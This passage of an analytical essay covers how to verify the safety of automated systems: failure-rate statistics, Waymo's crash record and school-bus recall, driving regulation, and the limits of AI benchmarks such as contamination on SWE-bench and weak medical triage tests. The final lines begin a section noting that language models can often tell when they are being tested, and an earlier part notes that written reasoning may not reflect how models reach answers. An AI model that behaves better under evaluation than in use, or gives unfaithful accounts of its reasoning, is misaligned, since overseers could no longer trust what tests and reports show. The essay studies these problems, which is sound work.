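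Bishop argues that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. This is reasonable, but it depends on driverless cars having the same mixture of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that never bumps into anything while parking but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have a very low crash rate and a high death rate. Crash counts are useful evidence about deaths only if someone also checks how severe the crashes are.

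His million miles would also be enough only if the cars had no crashes. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average about two reported crashes over that distance, so it would fail the test about 85% of the time. Showing that the cars crash 20% less often would take 65 million miles, or 65 years at Bishop's pace. A large fleet could drive that far, but showing a 20% reduction in deaths would take billions of miles.

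The same substitution is possible in medicine. A prescribing program that overlooks drug interactions will miss many before one kills a patient, so reviewers can learn more by counting missed interactions than by waiting for deaths.

### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers reached similar conclusions long before driverless cars. Aviation's target for a critical system is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure in 30 years from one system alone, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the zero-failure bound, showing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy running continuously.

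Littlewood and Strigini also argue that someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To give it an even chance of running for a billion more, that person would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failing.

Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough to verify very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies under test, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

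Repeatedly testing and repairing the software runs into the same limit, because frequent faults show up first, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that by the 40th failure of a military-style command and control system, engineers had tested it for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th failure, the ratio had risen to 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of use.

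Engineers have also tried having several separately written programs vote on each answer. If three programs each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Anyone who relies on independence to claim a very low failure rate has to show that the versions are independent, and testing that takes as long as testing the combined system.

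Developers can run software that makes separate decisions, such as whether to renew a prescription, on stored cases much faster than real patients arrive, which gives it an advantage over flight software. Butler and Finelli accept that this kind of testing can demonstrate very low failure rates for slow systems, but they add that somebody must still decide whether each answer was right. At five minutes a case, one doctor would need about 40 working years to grade a million prescriptions. If another program did the grading, its mistakes would limit what the test could show.

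Very reliable software is still possible. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but the evidence came from the many copies already in service, so people had to rely on the switches before anyone could know how reliable they were. Kalra and Paddock draw a similar lesson for cars and recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extremely low failure rates that way.

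Many regulators don't need such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. If doctors make a certain mistake in 2% of cases, a few hundred graded cases without it would be good evidence that a program does better. The same number of cases would provide almost no evidence if the mistake were a fatal one that doctors make once in a million cases.

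### What the bound takes for granted

The calculation assumes a fixed system, representative cases, independent failures and reviewers who notice every failure. When one of these assumptions is wrong, the true failure rate can be well above the bound.

The first is often false for commercial software, because, as Koopman notes, every update may invalidate earlier experience, and updates may come weekly.

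Cases are representative if they resemble those the system will handle once authorized. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to use its reliability in one setting to calculate its reliability in another. The bound can also hide differences within a single setting. If only 25 of the 250 patients were taking many drugs, the overall bound would be 1.2%, but the bound for patients like those 25 would be 11%. Doctronic's rule partly avoids this problem by requiring a separate 250 for each drug class, though it does not separate patients with simple cases from those with complicated ones.

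Cases are not independent when they are near copies of one another. Suppose the 250 prescriptions belonged to 50 patients with five each, and the software got each patient's prescriptions either all right or all wrong. The test would then contain only 50 independent cases, and the bound would be about 6%. Running the same model on thousands of similar requests in one afternoon can have the same effect.

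The assumption that reviewers notice every failure is perhaps the easiest to overlook. If they notice a share *d* of the errors, the chance that they report none in *n* cases is (1 − *dp*)ⁿ, and the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*dn*)

If reviewers catch half of all errors, 250 cases with no detected errors are consistent with a true error rate of up to 2.4%, instead of 1.2%. If they catch one error in ten, the upper limit is about 12%. A catch rate of half is plausible, since only about half of the airline instructors whom Ramsdale and colleagues tested gave a failing grade where the experts had. A doctor who approves dozens of correct renewals a day may be no more likely to notice an incorrect one.

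A regulator can measure the catch rate by slipping prescriptions with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers find. The regulator can then work out how much to raise the bound, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. But if reviewers never recognise a certain kind of error, perhaps because the software's explanation sounds sensible, *d* is zero for that error, and a million apparently clean cases would put no limit on how often it happens.

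## What driverless cars' mileage shows

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven almost as far as the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over that distance.

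### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95% refers to crashes in which anyone, inside or outside the Waymo, died or had an injury that police classed as incapacitating. The company reports a reduction of 94.8% before rounding and 55 crashes avoided, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had three. The same calculation can be done with its figures for individual cities.

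| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.6 | 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| All | 271.3 | 58 | 3 |

At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. (The upper figure exceeds the factor of 7.75 for three failures because this interval splits the 5% between its two ends.) Dividing both by the benchmark's 58 gives a reduction of between 85% and 99%, if the benchmark is right, so chance alone cannot explain the result. Chance could explain the 100% reduction Waymo reports in Atlanta, however, because cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of reaching the same mileage there without a serious crash.

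Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so the count could also change later. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction relative to human drivers from 95% to 90%. The figure for less severe crashes is steadier because there are more of them. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 that human drivers would have had.

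### Where the 58 comes from

Waymo starts with police-recorded crashes in the counties where it operates and official estimates of how far people drive there. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each county where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones.

Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100. Waymo's record counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

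Some of the remaining flaws bias the comparison against Waymo. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for injuries of any kind but not for serious injuries, so the human total of 58 may be too low.

The comparison could also make Waymo look safer than it is, because the benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Beating it does not show that Waymo drives better than a sober person in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo describes partly addresses this. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain very little of the gap. There is no comparable figure for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive sober.

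The comparison also favors Waymo because many of its cars are empty, but this can account for only a small part of the difference. Waymos drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), whereas a car with a human driver always contains somebody who could be hurt. Airbags, however, inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo had 82% fewer crashes that set one off in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries. Even if all these flaws together had doubled the human figure, the comparison would be three crashes against 29, still a 90% reduction.

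The count also leaves out some harm that a Waymo helps to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane. Two minutes later an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets and only crashes in which something touches the Waymo. Police data on human drivers have the same gap, but it matters more for a car that is unusually likely to stop where other drivers don't expect it.

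Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and fault was mixed or unclear in only four of the rest. When Waymo made mistakes, it was nearly always by being too cautious. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard, ran over his foot and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. The reviewers relied on Waymo's own accounts, but the company has little room to slant an account of being hit from behind at a red light.

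### The insurers' study

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published a smaller but still large estimate. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people report to the police. The study covers about 50 million miles driven up to the end of 2024, less than a fifth of Waymo's present total.

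The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Federal rules at the time made driverless-car companies report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. Removing those on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not really crashes left 736. The researchers read the description of each remaining incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

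Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that this is 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Chance variation in a count of 64 gives a range of roughly 60% to 76% for the reduction. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, which adds some uncertainty that this range does not include.

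Results varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. Waymo's own figures, however, show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The institute counted milder crashes, and it compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the crowded streets where Waymos spend much of their time. That comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco. An estimate for one city can depend heavily on how analysts choose the human benchmark.

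The institute criticized the federal data most sharply, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. The researchers found 50 reportable crashes by its rival Cruise and ten by another rival, Zoox, but without mileage they could not tell whether either number was good or bad. Even for Waymo, Teoh and colleagues consider it unsustainable to keep reading every crash description as fleets grow.

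*Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) explains that the number of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet expanded, but the rate per mile fell. Without the mileage, that record would look alarming. Understanding AI notes that Apollo Go, a large Chinese robotaxi service, has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars appeared to shut down all over Wuhan at once, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Miles driven by many copies of one system cannot rule out a fault that stops them all at the same time.

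### Deaths

RAND's figure of 275 million miles applies to a system that doesn't change and is involved in no deaths, but Waymo has updated its software many times, and people have died in crashes involving its cars.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. On January 19, 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a driverless Waymo that had stopped at a red light. The pile-up involved six cars and killed one person, according to SegmentFault. On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another car struck him and drove off, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025), and he died. The Waymo was traveling at 8 miles an hour, according to the federal filing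 reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

Neither death looks like Waymo's fault. The list may be incomplete, because the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) mentions a fatal collision without giving a date or place.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, below the 1.09 that RAND used for human drivers. But with so few deaths, the upper bound on the rate is 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. Waymo would need about 578 million miles with no more than two deaths to show that its cars are no deadlier than RAND's human drivers. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate covers every kind of American road and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash.

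Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, so it does not report them separately. It points instead to a test of its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence of ability, but Waymo designed and graded the test itself.

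If the cars are much safer than human drivers, more miles will help confirm it fairly soon. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million in the next six months. By RAND's method, confirming a death rate half the human one would take about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in a little over four years at that pace. Confirming a death rate 20% lower than the human one would take more than 50 years.

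### School buses in Austin

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign when children are getting on or off, and drivers must stop and wait until the bus retracts the sign. In the autumn of 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove past them.

The cause was a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. After that, the software in a car waiting for a school bus could classify the car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. Waymo explained this to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

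Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22. On the same day, in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around the front of a stopped school bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. Because Waymo's cars were by then covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it likely that there had been other such incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

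In a letter on November 5, Waymo told Austin ISD, the city's school district, that software updates were in place. The district replied on November 20, in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), that it had recorded 19 illegal passings of school buses since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during the hours when children travel to and from school.

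Waymo refused because it believed its latest software was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had sent the corrected software to its cars gradually between November 5 and 17, so some of the five later passings may have involved cars still running the old version. But by December 1 the district had issued a 20th citation, its spokesman told CBS News, as quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*.

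On December 10 Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It attributed 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told NPR that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2025).

The cars kept passing school buses, and at least one did so for a different reason. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker who advises cars in confusing situations. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed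 the bus.

The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes too far, because the board has given only a preliminary account and has not yet determined a probable cause. It is clear enough, though, that the car stopped and asked a human supervisor for help, as a good medical resident does when unsure, and that the supervisor gave the wrong answer. A regulator that authorizes such a car is also authorizing the people who answer its questions, so it has to examine them too.

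In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The incident rate could still have fallen sharply, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, while the later incidents could have come from a much longer period, with a growing fleet.

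According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is good news if it holds, but schools close for part of that period, and a car that passes a school bus isn't cited if no camera records it. The regulator is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

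Human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of school bus violations that Austin's school district has reported in the school year, School Bus Fleet notes. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so these totals don't show which is more likely to pass a given bus. That comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each has encountered. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, and how Waymo assesses its system's "competency" in obeying the signals on a bus.

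Waymo has had no serious-injury crash in Austin, where its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. Cars encounter stopped school buses on only a tiny share of their miles. None of the passings ended in a collision, so the crash record does not include them, and a regulator that looked only at crashes per mile would have found nothing wrong.

Waymo's cars had other narrow faults besides the one involving school buses. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In another recall, NHTSA warned that the cars might enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a fix, although it had refused a similar temporary limit around Austin's schools.

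A careful driver near a school might also slow down before seeing any child, even where no traffic signal requires it. According to NHTSA, on January 23, 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, near an elementary school at drop-off time, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to 6 miles an hour, faster than a person could have. Understanding AI asks whether the car should already have been going more slowly, since children were nearby and a 15-mile-an-hour school zone began 40 feet away.

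### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Waymo decides whether new software is safe enough to release by checking each candidate version against acceptance criteria, not by counting miles driven. It sets out the reasons for trusting this process in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. One of its tests compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is sober and watching the danger. After release, Waymo uses mileage to check whether the process works.

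This order is sensible because the public would otherwise bear the risk of finding out whether the software is safe. Waymo has the best operating record in the industry, yet it doesn't treat that record as sufficient grounds for releasing its next version. But the August 2025 software presumably passed the same process, and its fault was discovered only once the cars were driving among real school buses. Waymo then took about eight weeks from the first known case to finish installing a fix. Monitoring after release was therefore necessary to catch a fault that testing had missed, and the school district's cameras provided some of that monitoring.

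### What regulators require

States decide who may operate driverless cars. California, where the industry began, has separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. The federal government does not license the cars before they go on the road, but it can investigate and press for a recall afterwards, as it did over the school buses.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed adding a mileage requirement to these stages. Developers would have to complete 50,000 test miles for cars, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, before moving from one stage to the next. Driving 50,000 miles does very little to demonstrate safety. Human drivers in the insurers' study had about one police-reported crash every 246,000 miles, so a car that crashed ten times as often would still have about a 13% chance of finishing the test without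 a crash. At its late 2025 pace, Waymo's fleet covered 50,000 miles in just over four hours. The requirement makes more sense as a way to give the department a minimum amount of driving to examine, including the occasions when a test driver had to take over.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets no mileage requirement. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average of everyone on the road, which includes drunk drivers, so Waymo's 95% does not directly show whether its cars meet it. The Act also requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally as well as safely, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Under a test like that, repeatedly passing stopped school buses would count against a car even if it never hit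 anyone.

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for systems that keep a car in its lane, models how a competent driver reacts when another vehicle cuts in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Regulators can use the model to judge which collisions the automated system should have avoided. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and monitoring of the cars in use, and does not use a fixed number of miles as the test of safety.

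### Tesla's billions of miles

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has given much larger numbers. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, published in 2016, he expected regulators worldwide to require about 6 billion miles before they approved self-driving cars. In January 2026 he said that safe unsupervised driving would need roughly 10 billion miles of training data.

The first claim is about an operating record long enough to convince regulators. Its figure of 6 billion miles is in the range of RAND's estimates for proving a modest reduction in deaths, but the California, British and UN rules require nothing close to it. The second claim treats accumulated mileage as a qualification in itself. Whether Tesla's method needs 10 billion miles is an engineering question, but that mileage cannot be a general requirement, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, a year in which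 its driverless cars covered only 74,000 miles in Phoenix.

Most of Tesla's miles also have a human at the wheel whose job is to prevent crashes. Like the complication rates of supervised residents, these miles are weak evidence of what would happen without the supervisor. A useful record would include how often drivers had to intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

Tesla has run a small robotaxi service in Austin since 2025. It reported two crashes with injuries there in July 2025 and none between August and mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. The company removes nearly all the important details from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether this record reflects good driving or low mileage.

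## Whether test scores predict an AI system's behaviour in use

The software that sent Waymo's cars past stopped school buses had presumably passed the company's own tests first. A regulator that licenses AI by examination takes a similar risk, because it has to infer from a good score that the system will do the job well. With software, that inference rests on at least five premises:

1. The test is a fair sample of the work.
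2. The score reflects ability, and not answers the system has already seen.
3. Abilities that go together in people also go together in the system.
4. The system behaves in use as it does under test.
5. Users obtain the ability that the test measured.

Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers have found cases where each premise fails, though the evidence of failure is stronger for some premises than for others.

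### Whether the test resembles the work

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 benchmarks presented at leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% consisted entirely of tasks invented for the benchmark. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimated the uncertainty in their scores, so readers of the others could not easily tell whether a higher score reflected a better model or chance. Just over half offered any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

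Choosing test material for convenience can also distort the results. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review has weaknesses too. When two reviewers classified the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. It also covers subjects from coding to ethics. A regulator that commissions a test for one medical task should be able to do better than the average benchmark in the review.

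Medical exam questions already contain the relevant facts about the patient, so they don't test whether a model asks for them. A real patient may start with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", the opening line of a case in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and reveal a danger later, and in July 2026 they tried them on models close to those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply included home-care advice, before the patient had answered any questions.

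The patient who suspected food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped an insulin shot, which together with vomiting can signal a life-threatening emergency. None of the three models began by asking about chronic illness or medication. Any of them could probably have answered an exam question about that emergency, because the question would have mentioned the insulin. Four cases are too few to show how often models fail to ask for such information. In eight of the nine conversations where a patient announced a dangerous plan, the models did correct it.

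AI systems also score lower on real cases than on exams. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* reports a test of seven models on the records of 39,375 patients from a Greek emergency department. The two best models chose the same level of urgency as the doctors in 61.7% of cases. Doctors' mistakes may explain some of the disagreements, and the doctors had seen the patients, whereas the models had only the records.

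In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it had developed alongside its own health benchmark. The product advises the public on how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports an independent check. According to Hua and colleagues' summary of the results, the product told more than half of the patients with emergencies to see someone within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once.

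The best way to improve a test is to draw its tasks from the work the system will do. Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability precisely, then sampling tasks at random, or at random within categories. They note that a small, well-chosen set can be more informative than a large one chosen for convenience. For software that renews prescriptions, a regulator could take a random sample of last year's requests and add extra ones from patients on many drugs. But old records contain only what a doctor thought to ask and write down, so a test built from them cannot show whether the software asks the right questions.

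Simulated patients can test how software behaves in use, because they answer whatever it asks. *SIM-UT* (2026) ran more than 5,000 turns of conversation between simulated users and triage chatbots. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis at first, but tended to back down when the user played down the symptoms. Customer feedback would probably not reveal this fault, because people who have just persuaded themselves not to go to hospital tend to like a chatbot that agrees with them.

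Simulated patients also allow a direct comparison with clinicians. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulated psychiatric clinic, medical trainees beat the strongest medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of clinical skill. But the best models scored higher than human experts on expressed empathy and choice of treatment, so a regulator would have to decide which of these abilities the role requires. Simulated patients may also not behave like real ones, because the patient is usually played by another language model, which will probably leave out or misdescribe only what its designers thought of.

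### Remembered answers

A model can score well because its training data contained the test's questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, is the clearest example. It consists of 500 real bugs from 12 public software projects. The model is given a description of a bug and the code as it was before the bug was fixed, and has to write its own fix, which hidden automated tests accept or reject. The original programmers' fixes are also public, so AI developers can easily collect them along with the rest of their training data.

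In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. Each of the three models could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem given only its identification number.

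OpenAI also examined 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently, and found that 59.4% had serious faults. Some of the automatic checks rejected any repair that did not use a function name the description never mentioned. Faulty checks lower a capable model's score. Memory raises it, and can also get a model past a faulty check. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the checks required but the description did not ask for. It had apparently learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

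About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most about 84%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. Close to that limit, a model could raise its score as easily by remembering more as by programming better. The research group Epoch AI tracks scores on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed".

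Medical exams are open to the same problem, since practice questions with worked answers are easy to find online. The obvious fix is to keep the questions private, as exam boards do for people. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources.

But secrecy makes a test's faults harder to find, because outsiders cannot inspect the questions. Three experts had checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and OpenAI later needed at least six engineers per problem to find the faults they had missed. The questions may also stop being secret once the regulator uses them, because many models run on their developer's computers, and the developer can record whatever the regulator sends.

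Repeated attempts can inflate a score even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a program, each of which would get 80% right in the long run, to a test of 100 questions. Chance moves each score by about four points in either direction. If it affects each score independently, the best version will score about 87%, and the developer can report only that score. A regulator could limit the number of attempts, as licensing boards often do for people, or use new questions each time. Hospital cases from after a model's training ended are a good source of new questions, because the model cannot have trained on them.

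### Abilities that come apart

A doctor who can pick the right diagnosis from five options can usually name it without the list, and can explain why the other four are wrong. Examiners rely on links between abilities like these when they use a few hundred questions to assess everything a doctor does. Those links may also help explain why internists' certification scores predicted their patients' survival. They exist because of how people learn, and an AI model learns differently.

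Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 models on 29 cases, revealing the facts in stages. All the models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms before the test results are in. Scoring only the final diagnoses would have hidden this weakness.

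Other researchers have altered exam questions to see whether models can still answer them. *Green Shielding* (2026) reports that hiding the answer options reduced accuracy by 22.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American licensing exam. On a harder set the drop was only 3.9%, but the model got just 19.3% right without the options, so its accuracy had little room to fall. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) describes questions altered so that several answers, or none, could be right. Accuracy fell significantly, and the fall was substantial when the model had to recognise that no option was correct, as doctors must when the first few explanations don't fit.

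Irrelevant information can also lower a model's accuracy, which matters in practice because patients often mention irrelevant things. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports that adding one irrelevant sentence containing a medical term to practice questions for neurosurgeons lowered accuracy by up to 20.4%. Accuracy fell less for proprietary models than for freely available ones.

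Some of these drops are weaker evidence about the model than they seem. According to *CLEAR* (2026), accuracy falls with each wrong option added. One small model got 75.4% of MedQA questions right with one wrong option and 56.3% with four. But a guess is also less likely to be right when there are more options. If that model knew the answers to 50.8% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score 75.4% with one wrong option and about 61% with four. Guessing therefore explains about 15 of the 19 points it lost. Doctors would probably lose some marks on altered questions too, so the fairest comparison would give doctors and models the same altered questions.

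Examiners often ask a human candidate to explain an answer, because a good explanation suggests that she did not guess. This works less well with an AI model. *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026) reports that removing steps from the written reasoning of three leading models of 2025 lowered their accuracy by only 2 to 8 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 86% to 78%, in Claude 4.1 Opus. The models may have filled in the missing steps from those that remained, or they may often reach an answer some other way and then write a plausible account of it.

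Most of these figures come from models of 2025 or earlier, which stronger ones have since replaced, so the drops may now be smaller. Conversations that Hua and colleagues ran in July 2026 suggest that performance is still somewhat uneven. All three models opened with warnings and questions when the patient wrote "chest hurt", but they were much more likely to start with home remedies when an equally dangerous case began with a harmless-sounding complaint.

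To fix this problem, an examiner has to test each required ability separately, in several wordings, instead of inferring one from another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a check from psychology. If several benchmarks measure clinical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate with each other more strongly than with scores on benchmarks of something else, such as programming. A statistical model can then separate the shared ability from the peculiarities of each test.

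Scores can show whether a set of tests gives consistent results across the models examined so far, but a new model may have a different pattern of strengths. Testers also cannot try every wording of a question. Even in people, test results are less closely related than examiners would like, as the designers of American airline tests found with workload management.

### Conduct under test and in use

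People know when an examiner is in the room and may behave better because of it. Language models can often tell as well.

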